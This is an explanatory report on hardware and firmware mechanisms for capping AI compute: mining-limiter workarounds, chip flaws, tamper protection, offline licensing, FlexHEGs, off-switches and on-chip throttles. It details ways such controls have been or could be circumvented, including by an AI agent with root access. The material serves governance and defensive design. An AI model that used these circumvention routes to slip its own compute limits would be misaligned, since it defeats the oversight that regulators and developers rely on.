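NVIDIA tried again in May 2021. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (Smith, 2021) reports that newly made RTX 3060 cards had revised firmware that required a minimum driver version. NVIDIA also added the limiter to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it had sold without one since late 2020. *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* (Wuebbling) says that the reduced rate did not apply to cards people had already bought. The original RTX 3060 cards could therefore still run the faulty driver.

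The revised limiter lasted longer. According to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022), the mining software company NiceHash announced in August 2021 that it could reach 70% of a limited card's full mining speed. In May 2022, it announced software that restored full speed on all but two of the limited models. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) mentions a video test that supported the claim. Later that month, Harmer's *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* (2022) reported that people had partly or fully circumvented all three versions of the limiter.

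The revised limiter therefore held mining near the intended 50% for about three months and had some effect for about a year. This may have been useful to NVIDIA, because Ethereum stopped using GPU mining in September 2022, about 16 months after the revised cards appeared. But it would be too short for a limit that has to last for an AI chip's lifetime. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes that lifetime is about three years.

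NVIDIA itself removed the limiter in October 2022. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test in which a new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate from 75 million to 103 million guesses per second on a cryptocurrency closely related to Ethereum. NVIDIA could lift the restriction on cards it had already sold just by changing the driver.

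Cards with the mining limiter ran at full speed unless the driver detected mining, whereas the cards that Nouveau's developers could not speed up stayed slow until signed firmware raised their clocks. The mining limiter's failure is therefore strong evidence against limits that depend on a driver to trigger them, but weak evidence against firmware limits in general.

### Two flaws that chipmakers acknowledged

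Intel (2019) disclosed that a privileged user could undermine Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature meant to protect programs even from the machine's administrator, by changing the processor's voltage through software. Intel supplied firmware updates that lock the voltage to its default settings. The flaw affects security only on machines with SGX turned on, and Intel knew of no real-world attacks that used it.

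AMD acknowledged in February 2025 that some of its processors did not properly check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that helps a processor carry out instructions, so an administrator might be able to load a malicious version. AMD fixed the check with microcode and BIOS updates. On servers that use AMD's system for protecting virtual machines from their host, customers can confirm through attestation that the host has the fix. In *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a notice from the server maker MiTAC, AMD says it had received no reports of such an attack.

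Both flaws weakened protections that were supposed to hold against an administrator, though neither involved someone lifting a compute ceiling. Intel's flaw came from voltage adjustment, an ordinary tuning feature that some owners use to save power or gain speed. Few would have thought of it as a way to attack protected software. A manufacturer that adds a compute ceiling has to check every other control it gives the operator for similar side effects.

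Both fixes also needed the cooperation of other companies and the machines' owners. Intel and AMD sent updates to computer manufacturers, which had to prepare them for individual products. Intel says it cannot control when manufacturers release them. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a security notice for the Linux system, explains that operating-system updates alone cannot fully fix AMD's flaw. Fourteen months after AMD's bulletin, the notice still urged administrators to check whether they had installed the necessary BIOS update.

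Most owners want security updates because flaws put their own data at risk, but the owner of a chip with a compute ceiling may prefer to keep a flaw that lets them exceed it. Even a perfect fix has no effect if the owner keeps the old firmware. Attestation would at least let an outsider see who had not updated, unless the flaw also let the owner forge the report.

### What a firmware limit depends on

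A firmware limit needs a signature check that reliably rejects unapproved code, and some AMD processors lacked one. The manufacturer must also guard its signing keys and control what it signs, since it can accidentally sign software that lacks the limit, as NVIDIA did.

To reduce the risk of such an accident, a company could sign test software with a separate key that retail products reject. It could also require several people to approve each release.

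Old firmware versions are also a danger, because the signature on a flawed version normally remains valid after the manufacturer fixes the flaw. The chip therefore needs a permanent record of the oldest version it may accept. It could keep this record in a monotonic counter, which O'Gara and colleagues describe as a counter that can go up but not down and that keeps its value when the power is off. For values that seldom change, they suggest burning one fuse for each increase. The manufacturer could burn a fuse whenever it fixes a serious flaw, and the chip would then refuse older versions.

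A minimum version number does not block a faulty release that is newer than the minimum. NVIDIA's faulty test driver, for example, belonged to a newer series than the minimum driver for the revised RTX 3080. A deny list, like the one in Secure Boot, can block a particular release.

Blocking old versions also removes a way to recover when an update goes wrong. AMD had to consider this when it introduced a new signature format, because machines with an old BIOS could not load microcode in that format. According to Ubuntu, AMD let those machines use one last compatible release from October 2025 so they would not fall back to the even older microcode in their BIOS. This helped owners who were slow to update, but a manufacturer trying to restrain an unwilling owner might not be able to allow such an exception.

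The limit also should not depend on code that the operator can replace. Even a signed driver is replaceable if the operator can switch to another signed version that lacks the limit. Firmware inside the GPU is a safer place for the limit, provided that the chip stays slow or does not start when that firmware fails to load.

### Why possession is a harder case

An AI agent with root access, or an administrator working remotely, can attack a firmware limit only through software. Someone who has the machine can also interfere with the hardware that the firmware relies on. Designers have mostly built chip security to protect users from other people, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, but here the user may be the attacker.

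Authentic signed firmware can still act on false information. A power limit, for example, depends on a measurement of the chip's power. On many graphics cards, part of the measuring circuit is on the board outside the chip, where someone who has the card can reach it. If the reading is too low, the firmware will allow too much power even though it is working as designed.

A limit that applies for a fixed period needs a trustworthy clock. Changes in temperature or the power supply can make a clock run fast or slow, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest one that continually corrects for its surroundings. The clock might also delete important keys if its sensors detected something abnormal.

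A limit on total computation also needs a trustworthy meter. Existing GPUs already count operations to help programmers find faults and improve performance, but users can reset the counters. Saving the count safely is also difficult, because flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, is too slow to record every operation and wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest saving the count about once an hour and keeping a small reserve of electricity to save it again if the power fails.

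Without the reserve, a power failure just before an hourly save could erase a large part of the count. For an H100 running at its peak dense 16-bit rate, the meter could lose

989 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

Another approach is to round the count up each time the chip starts. Any error would then reduce the holder's remaining allowance instead of increasing it.

The holder can also take a product apart and reuse its components. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming graphics cards for AI work in data centres. To discourage this, a manufacturer could pair components so that they work only with each other.

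Current AI chips were not designed to resist physical attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND report which found that the H100's security features do not protect the GPU's operation from such attacks. NVIDIA developed these features for cloud computing, where the provider controls access to the building and the main concern is keeping customers' data separate.

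### Protection against tampering

O'Gara and colleagues define four kinds of protection. The last column of the table gives the main condition each one needs to work.

| Protection | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | Makes tampering impossible for every relevant attacker | A correct estimate of the strongest attacker |
| Tamper-resistant | Makes tampering too expensive for some attackers | A cost higher than the attacker's likely gain |
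| Tamper-evident | Lets an inspector notice tampering quickly and cheaply | Inspectors with access, and consequences for cheating |
| Tamper-respondent | Reacts to tampering, for example by deleting keys | Reliable detection and few false alarms |

A product can combine several of these. One design encloses the chip in a fine mesh of wires and, if anything breaks the mesh, deletes the keys the chip needs to start. The sensors need electricity, so the enclosure would also need a battery for shipping and storage. Another design avoids the battery by calculating a key from measurements of tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. Damage changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer calculate the right key.

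Engineers already use enclosures of this kind to protect cryptographic equipment, but AI chips are harder to enclose. They draw hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let the resulting heat out without leaving an opening for tampering. The enclosure also prevents staff from reaching the chip to repair it.

False alarms could be expensive. Suppose each enclosure gives a false alarm once every 30 years on average. A cluster of 100,000 chips, about the size that O'Gara and colleagues describe for leading developers, would have around nine false alarms a day. If each one permanently disabled a chip, the owner would lose more than 3,000 chips a year. A company is unlikely to accept that voluntarily, so the response might have to be reversible by an inspector.

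### Ansari's three kinds of adversary

How much protection is enough depends on who wants to defeat it. Ansari divides adversaries into three tiers.

| Tier | Adversary | Likely methods | Aim of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies avoiding costs or reporting rules | Mostly software | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| 2 | Well-resourced groups outside government, in places with weak enforcement | Some physical attacks, using equipment anyone can buy | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
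| 3 | Nation-states | Work on individual chips in specialist laboratories, or interference with the supply chain | Ensure that tampering leaves evidence |

Ansari thinks that existing techniques, such as signed firmware and secure start-up, can in principle handle the first tier. The mining limiter is a reason for caution, because it lasted only about a year even though NVIDIA used signature checks and its opponents included an ordinary software company. Better engineering would probably have helped, since much of the weakness came from the driver's role.

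The limiter's history also shows a difficulty with making evasion cost more than compliance. In March 2021, Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit. If the limiter halved that, removing it was worth $2.50 a day to the owner of one card, which would not pay for much research, but $250,000 a day across 100,000 cards. Once NiceHash found a software workaround, it could give every customer a copy at almost no extra cost. A designer therefore has to compare the cost of finding a software flaw with the total gain to everyone who could use it.

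A physical attack usually has to be repeated on each device. Ansari argues that even a powerful state could not realistically alter thousands of chips one at a time. The more serious danger is that a state secretly changes a chip's design or manufacture, so that every copy has the same weakness.

### Is tamper-evidence enough?

Ansari concludes that protection need not be perfect, and that the right standard is tamper-evidence, as in nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot physically stop a country from misusing its nuclear material, but it looks for signs of cheating by comparing records with the material on site, inspecting facilities, and using cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. An equivalent body for AI could keep a register of chips, visit data centres and examine a sample of the hardware.

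The argument is strongest when a cheater has to alter many chips. If a fraction p of the chips show signs of tampering and inspectors examine n chips at random from a large stock, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and has altered 1% of them. A random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. If the country had altered 10%, a sample of 30 would be about as likely to include one. So inspectors would not need to examine every chip, and a country that altered only a few to avoid detection would gain little computing power.

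These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they missed half, the sample of 300 would expose the country that altered 1% of its chips only about 78% of the time. O'Gara and colleagues warn that inspections can only be so thorough and would prefer features that prevent tampering altogether. They also note that as chips become more complex, it gets harder both for attackers to locate the right circuits and for inspectors to spot malicious changes.

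Physical inspection also misses other kinds of cheating. A software workaround like NiceHash's may leave no mark on the card, so inspectors would also have to check the firmware and software through attestation. A weakness added at the factory may not look like tampering, because every chip of that model would have it. To find it, inspectors would need a trusted design to compare the chips with.

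Chips are also easier to hide than nuclear material. As Ansari acknowledges, they are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them with radiation sensors. Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so a complete register is as important as the seals.

Timing is a greater problem, because an operator who alters the chips just after a quarterly inspection may have nearly three months of unrestricted use. Inspectors may later prove what happened, but they cannot undo the computation. Ansari notes that people can copy a trained AI model, which makes it harder to contain than nuclear material. Evidence that arrives weeks later is also of little use when the ceiling is meant to slow a dangerous AI system during an emergency.

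Ansari's tiers rank adversaries mainly by their resources, but the value of tamper-evidence depends at least as much on whether they mind being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use a classification from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues that separates attackers who will spend heavily but want to stay hidden from those who do not care about being discovered. A government that has signed a treaty and fears other countries' reactions may belong to the first group, even if it has the best laboratories in the world, while a smuggler with far fewer resources may belong to the second and would never let an inspector in.

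Tamper-evidence is therefore a reasonable standard for an agreement between governments that accept inspections and have something to lose by cheating. It works poorly for smuggled chips or for a country that has decided to leave the agreement, so in those cases the chips have to resist tampering or disable themselves. Designers have to expect that a sufficiently determined state will eventually defeat some of these chips.

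## What ceilings have been proposed below the operating system?

NVIDIA's mining limiter left a card at full speed until the driver detected mining. Several proposals for AI chips reverse that default, so a chip stops working unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. James Petrie, who wrote or co-wrote several of these designs, compares the idea to a deadman's switch, the control that stops a train when its operator lets go. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that a regulator has no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that its owner has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The owner can block an order to stop, but cannot forge a renewal without the right cryptographic key.

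### A security module on every chip

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published one such proposal in 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date. Where the rules required it, the module would also check for an operating licence, a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

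Some commercial hardware already works in a similar way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Intel On Demand, a scheme for activating extra features on Xeon server processors after purchase.

Owners can decline to install security fixes, a problem Intel and AMD could not solve when they fixed their own chips' flaws. The CNAS module's firmware check addresses this because a chip with old firmware would not run. The check also gives great power to whoever signs the updates, since a new version could contain new limits as well as repairs.

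The scheme works only if the module is sound and the holders of the signing keys are trustworthy. According to CNAS, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have many of the necessary features. It estimates that leading firms could add the rest, mainly protection against tampering, with 18 months to 4 years of work. It suggests using a firmware update in the meantime to add a simple operating licence to exported chips.

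### Offline licensing in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes how such a firmware licence might work. The design is called offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection. The chip's owner can request a licence by email and carry the file to the machine.

Each licence states how many clock cycles it allows, which chip may use it, and its own serial number. A regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key for checking the signature. The chip then follows these steps:

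1. After its firmware passes the start-up signature check, the chip looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before, allows a plausible number of cycles and has the regulator's signature.
3. If there is no valid licence, the chip reports an error and does no computation.
4. If there is one, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
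5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

A user with root access can give the chip any file, but only a file signed by the regulator will add to the meter. The same restriction applies to an AI agent with root access, unless its developer also lets it use the account that requests licences. Petrie expects the firmware to be simpler than NVIDIA's mining limiter because the chip does not have to detect what kind of work it is doing.

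As with other firmware limits, licensing depends on the manufacturer keeping its signing key secret, because a thief could use the key to sign firmware that ignores licences. The chip also needs a meter that its owner cannot alter and a reliable record of used licences.

Petrie suggests storing that record in spare fuses, of which a chip might have only tens or hundreds. Suppose a chip has 100, burns one for each licence, and has a working life of three years. Each licence would have to last about 11 days on average, so a regulator could not plan on renewing permission every day. The chip also loses whatever remains of its current licence when it is switched off.

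An alternative needs no permanent record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs that request. An old signature can't be reused, but every restart requires a new one.

### How a quota limits the total

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. Suppose a chip can perform 500,000 operations per cycle, slightly fewer than an H100, and run at up to 2 GHz. The most it can do with one licence is

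10¹⁵ × 500,000 = 5 × 10²⁰ operations

At 2 GHz, the licence lasts 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days. If an administrator caps the clock at 1 GHz, the licence lasts 11.6 days but covers the same number of operations.

| Limit on the chip | Most operations in 10 days | Most operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None (2 GHz) | 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 8.6 × 10²¹ |
| Clock cap of 1 GHz | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| One licence, at 2 GHz | 5 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²⁰ |
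| One licence, with a 1 GHz cap | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²⁰ |

With one licence, the total stops at 5 × 10²⁰ however long the chip runs, which a clock cap alone cannot achieve.

A licence in clock cycles measures time more closely than work, because a chip waiting for data still uses up its allowance. If a job keeps the arithmetic units busy for a quarter of the cycles, the licence covers about 1.25 × 10²⁰ useful operations. The quota is therefore a firm upper limit on what the owner can compute but a poor estimate of what they have computed.

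A regulator that stops issuing licences also has to wait for the existing ones to run out. If each chip in the example has three unused licences, it can run at full speed for another 17 days. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

### A separate processor that enforces the rules

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs, could enforce more complicated rules than a cycle count. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything it communicates with. This processor can inspect the data and instructions that pass in and out, sign reports about them, and block work that breaks a rule. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips.

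The rules might, for example, limit the total computation in a training run or require a licence only for runs above a certain size. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of governments could set them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an update process in which the guarantee processor has a list of authorised parties and accepts new firmware only if enough of them have signed it. An update can also change the list, so the parties that control updates can decide who controls later ones.

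The rules can have an expiry date. In one proposed example, a device must install a firmware update every three months or stop working. In a milder version, a device that missed the update would keep a fixed set of basic permissions, such as running small clusters or particular programs that the authorities have already approved. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a circuit separate from the guarantee processor deletes the device's secret keys and may also destroy the AI chip. The separation is meant to prevent anyone from triggering the circuit remotely.

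An owner could also use a FlexHEG to make what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, a rule the owner chooses but cannot remove for a fixed period. This would suit an AI developer that wants to slow its own agents but does not trust itself to keep an operating-system cap in place.

Users of the design have to trust several new things, including the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the factories that make them and the parties that sign updates. To make that trust easier, the designers want the processor to be open source, so that outsiders can compare sample chips with the published plans.

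FlexHEGs are still at an early stage. According to the forum post *Can hardware save us from software*, developers demonstrated a prototype in November 2024, the same month FlexHEG projects received about $4 million. That prototype appears to be the one Petrie and Aarne describe as measuring a chip's power use from outside. Measuring power use is much simpler than controlling everything that enters and leaves the chip.

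### Thousands of locks inside one chip

Petrie's 2025 design, the embedded off-switch, spreads thousands of small "security blocks" through the AI chip, so there is no single module or processor for an attacker to defeat. Each block controls a minor but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right place.

When the power comes on, every block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip sends it to the authorising body, probably through the owner. If that body approves, it signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip can no longer calculate correctly.

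Each licence must match a new random number, so the blocks do not need to keep a record of old licences. They also store only a public key, so an attacker who examines a block under a microscope finds no secret to copy.

The blocks would be small. Petrie estimates about 40,000 transistors for each, so 10,000 blocks would need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would add about 0.5%. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie wants the design to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock more than 10,000 chips and, more ambitiously, an open attempt by a state.

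Having many blocks does not help if they all share a flaw, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs, including some with different kinds of cryptography and some with none. Another weakness, according to Ansari, is that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface with no single sealed boundary around them.

The key for checking licences is part of the permanent circuitry, so an attacker cannot replace it, but neither can the regulator if a thief steals the matching private key. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key unlocks only some of them.

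### Splitting a task across chips

Large training runs use thousands of chips, so a limit on each chip does not directly limit the run. A regulator can add up the licences it has issued to an owner, and splitting a job across that owner's chips does not increase the total. But a company may need many licences for harmless work.

Take a company with 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example and 20 licences for each, enough for about four months at full speed. Together they allow up to

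10,000 × 20 × 5 × 10²⁰ = 10²⁶ operations

The company could use all of this computation to answer customers' questions, to do ten training runs of 10²⁵ operations each, or to do a single run of 10²⁶. The meters on the chips would give the same readings in each case. To prevent only the largest run, the regulator has to know which computations are part of the same training run.

Petrie and Aarne propose that whenever one guarantee processor sends data to another, it attaches a log of the operations on every chip that could have contributed to that data. The log has to list each chip separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 operations, and A would add these to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although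 the chips have done only 3,000. With separate entries, A can identify 2,000 of B's 3,000 as its own and avoid counting them again. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes of data that the chips normally exchange.

A developer could also split a run over time by training a model up to the limit, saving it, and then loading it as if it were ordinary new data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could accept large amounts of outside data only after an auditor had checked its source or a long delay had passed. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷, and the nine waits between them would add 27 months.

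Some splitting would still be hard to detect. A developer can build a system from several separately trained neural networks and send every question to whichever network handles it best. Each network might stay under the limit, and the chips would have no simple way to identify them as parts of the same system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse as its parts get smaller, so they suggest setting the limit low enough to allow for this.

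Regulators could instead restrict how many chips can exchange data at high speed. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind in which developers trained a model across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity and got similar performance. Regulators could also require approval for each job before a chip runs it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as moderately feasible within two to five years, but warns that whoever approves the jobs may need substantial access to a developer's algorithms. Companies and governments would be reluctant to give a rival that access.

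A quota does not count work done on chips that lack the mechanism. Rohlf (2024), a security engineer's critique of these proposals, argues that there is "no protection at all" unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has the mechanism, because an adversary will use the ones that do not. This claim is too strong for very large training runs, since an adversary who needs 100,000 chips gains little from finding 5,000 without the mechanism. The objection is more serious for work that needs only a few chips.

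### Speed of deployment and strength

The designs that companies could introduce soonest are also the easiest to defeat. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate firmware licensing as easy to introduce within a year but low in resistance to tampering, and FlexHEGs as highly resistant but several years away. The table compares these ratings with the designers' own estimates.

| Design | Estimated time | Strength against tampering |
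|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | Within 12 months | Low, especially against physical attack |
| CNAS security module | 18 months to 4 years of development | Depends on how well the maker hardens it |
| FlexHEG built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in leading AI work | High, if the enclosure works |
| Embedded off-switches | Years to design, manufacture and replace older chips | High by design |

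The review takes its one-year figure from Petrie, so it is not independent evidence for that figure. Petrie also says the development time is hard to estimate without details of the chips' internal design, which manufacturers do not publish.

The long estimate for built-in hardware comes from Petrie and Aarne, who allow one to four years for chipmakers to change their designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for newer chips to make the previous generation uncompetitive for leading AI development. A chipmaker that began work at the end of 2026 would therefore have the new chips in place between 2030 and 2034. The two designers had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) still cites their estimate that the technology may need "several years".

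Manufacturers could save time by adding hardware to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne's main candidate is the network interface controller, the component that connects a server's chips to the rest of the data centre. Data already passes through it, and a company other than the GPU's maker can supply a replacement. But a part a technician can add is easier to separate from the chip, so the two would need a strong enclosure around them.

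A regulator can use more than one design. Petrie proposes using the same licences for firmware and for later hardware, so the approval process would not have to change. Ansari recommends adapting the counters in existing chips for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and using guarantee processors where the parties trust each other less. As of April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering as needing research and development.

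### Is special hardware necessary?

Lennart Heim, a co-author of a RAND report on hardware mechanisms for AI, argued in 2024 that software or firmware might achieve many of the same goals. If so, governments could avoid years of chip development.

FlexHEG's designers accept part of this argument. According to Petrie and Aarne, software can already use the security features of modern processors to produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. They think this may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the system. But such software records only what it runs, so it cannot stop the developer from using other software that keeps no record.

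Firmware licensing can stop a chip from running, and it can be useful without being perfect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports adding it to export controls to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

However, that reduction could disappear quickly if someone found a software flaw that applied to every chip. Rohlf stresses this danger, and the mining limiter's history illustrates it. Heim's argument is therefore most convincing when the chip's owner broadly accepts the rules and an inspector can visit. It is weak for smuggled chips, whose owners have strong reasons to look for a flaw and share it.

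### Who should hold the licence keys?

A general operating licence lets its issuer remotely disable someone else's computers. A government could use this power against political opponents, foreign companies or an ally it had fallen out with, and a manufacturer could use it to punish a customer. Petrie would let chipmakers distribute licences signed by a regulator but not approve them, because chipmakers have commercial interests in the decision.

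The usual proposal is to divide the power to sign licences among several parties. If a licence needs k signatures from a group of n, a thief must steal k keys to forge one. But if n − k + 1 members refuse to sign, the others cannot renew it. The table shows the effect for a group of five governments.

| Signatures needed | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence | Refusals needed to block a renewal |
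|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring every government's signature gives the best protection against forgery, but it also lets any one of them shut down the chips. If one signature is enough, no government can shut them down alone, but each can renew its own chips even if the others object. For rule changes, by contrast, a high threshold protects owners from new restrictions, as long as the existing rules do not expire when the governments disagree.

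Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". Their fallback permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights, would let owners continue some kinds of work even if nobody renewed their licences. A mistake in these permissions would be hard to correct, because any power to force a correction on owners could also be used to take the permissions away. The designers also suggest using FlexHEGs only to verify what a chip has done, with no power to stop it. FlexHEGs limited in this way could not be used to shut chips down, but they could not enforce a ceiling either.

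### Faults and new ways to attack

A licence system can disable chips whose owners have done nothing wrong if the renewal service loses its connection or the regulator loses its keys. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, emergency delivery by satellite or on a physical storage device, and backup keys in several places. Longer licences give engineers more time to repair a fault, but they delay a deliberate shutdown.

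A design error in the chip would be worse, because the manufacturer could not fix permanent circuits with an update. Petrie replies that chipmakers already include many components that could ruin a chip if they failed, and know how to test them. But those components do not normally have to stop the chip on purpose, so the off-switch would need tests for stopping the chip when it should run and for letting it run when it should stop.

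The mechanism could also let an enemy permanently disable the chips, without going near them, by destroying every copy of the licence keys. The embedded off-switches also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of apparently random data for each round of licences. The operator of a secure data centre with no outside connections might worry that this data contained stolen secrets.

The Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s, is a poor precedent for government-backed hardware. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes its built-in back door, which gave officials access to private data. The paper argues that a well-designed mechanism needs neither a back door nor secret monitoring, and gives the security module in Apple's iPhones as a better model. However, Apple's module mainly serves the phone's owner, whereas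 the owner of a licensed chip will want proof that the mechanism only enforces the licence. Publishing the design and letting independent experts take sample chips apart would help, but both take time, and CNAS warns that a rushed mechanism could force difficult compromises between security and usability.

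## Can a chip throttle AI work from inside?

In July 2026, Ma and colleagues proposed circuits inside a GPU that make large language models run several times slower while slowing most other programs much less. An operating licence either lets a chip run or stops it, but whoever controls these circuits can choose how far to slow the chip. Because the chip keeps working, a false alarm does less damage than a shutdown would.

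The throttle is meant to keep working even if an AI agent has root access or a person has the chip in hand, as long as neither can alter the chip's circuits. The design therefore relies on the factory to build those circuits as designed. The chip has no register, file or driver command that software could use to turn the throttle off.

### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and adds each token to the text before calculating the next. According to *GreenLLM* (2025), prefill largely determines how long a user waits for the first token.

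The two phases strain different parts of a GPU. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in memory outside the arithmetic units, so the GPU has to fetch them before using them. In prefill, the GPU uses each weight it fetches for every token in the prompt, while in decode for a single user, it uses each fetched weight for only one token.

The H200 in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* can perform 989 trillion operations and fetch 4.8 trillion bytes per second:

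989 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 206 operations per byte

Work that performs fewer than 206 operations per byte leaves the arithmetic units waiting for memory. Decode for one user performs about one useful operation per byte. The large matrix multiplications in prefill perform far more than 206, so the arithmetic units limit their speed. A server can make decode more efficient by serving many users at once, because each weight is then used for one token per user.

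### Cutting ten resources to an eighth

Ma and colleagues modelled an A100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU from 2020, in Accel-Sim, a cycle-by-cycle GPU simulator. They represented each phase, prefill and decode, with one matrix multiplication, using dimensions from the language model Mixtral. The prefill multiplication handles a prompt of 4,096 tokens, and the decode multiplication produces one token for each of 128 requests. Both use the same block of about 50 million weights.

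The experiment focused on the memory system. Each of the GPU's multiprocessors has its own small, fast shared memory. An on-chip network called the interconnect links all of them to a larger L2 cache, which keeps copies of recently used data. The main memory lies beyond the cache.

The table shows how much speed was lost when Ma and colleagues cut each resource to an eighth of its normal level or made each of the two delays eight times longer.

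| Resource | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnect clock | 87% | 59% |
| L2 cache clock | 70% | 30% |
| Main memory clock | 60% | 68% |
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% |
| Main memory delay | 12% | 36% |
| Shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% |
| L2 cache response rate | 66% | 19% |
| Width of the connection to main memory | 34% | 51% |
| L2 cache size, by removing sets | 71% | 1% |
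| L2 cache size, by removing ways | 80% | 3% |

An 80% loss of speed means the work takes five times as long. If one resource alone determined the speed, cutting that resource to an eighth would reduce it by 87.5%. The measured loss is close to that, so the interconnect's clock almost completely determines the speed of prefill at that level.

In several of the other results, one phase slows down much more than the other. Prefill loses almost nothing when the L2 cache responds slowly, because the GPU has enough other calculations to do while it waits. But prefill uses the same data repeatedly, so it slows down badly when less of that data fits in the cache. Decode has too little other work to hide a long delay, and it reuses little of the weight data it reads.

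To estimate the effect on whole models, Ma and colleagues added up the simulated times of the main calculations in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The pattern was similar for all three. The team left out many smaller steps, which they expect to take little time, and used an approximation for part of DeepSeek's decode phase.

### Why not lower the clock?

Slowing the interconnect or the main memory cuts the speed of both phases by more than half, which none of the other eight changes does. A clock cap would also be familiar to engineers, since GPUs already adjust their clocks to save power.

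Ma and colleagues set clock caps aside because the caps slow all work alike. Every program that moves data across the chip uses the interconnect, from language models to weather simulations. Slowing the main memory also creates congestion elsewhere in the chip. Ma and colleagues still consider the interconnect and L2 clocks reasonable options for prefill. Their tests on other software compare the chosen mechanisms with switching off processor cores, not with slower clocks, so the case against clock caps rests more on how the chip works than on a direct comparison.

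The three clocks in the table don't include the main GPU clock, which root can lock with nvidia-smi. On real chips, lowering that clock can do little to slow decode, the stage in which a model generates its output. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* reports that holding an H200 to 780 MHz instead of 1,980 MHz slowed decode by about 1% or less in nearly all runs of about 1,000 output tokens. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) found that frequencies above 400 MHz made no difference to decode time. In both studies, lowering the clock did slow prefill.

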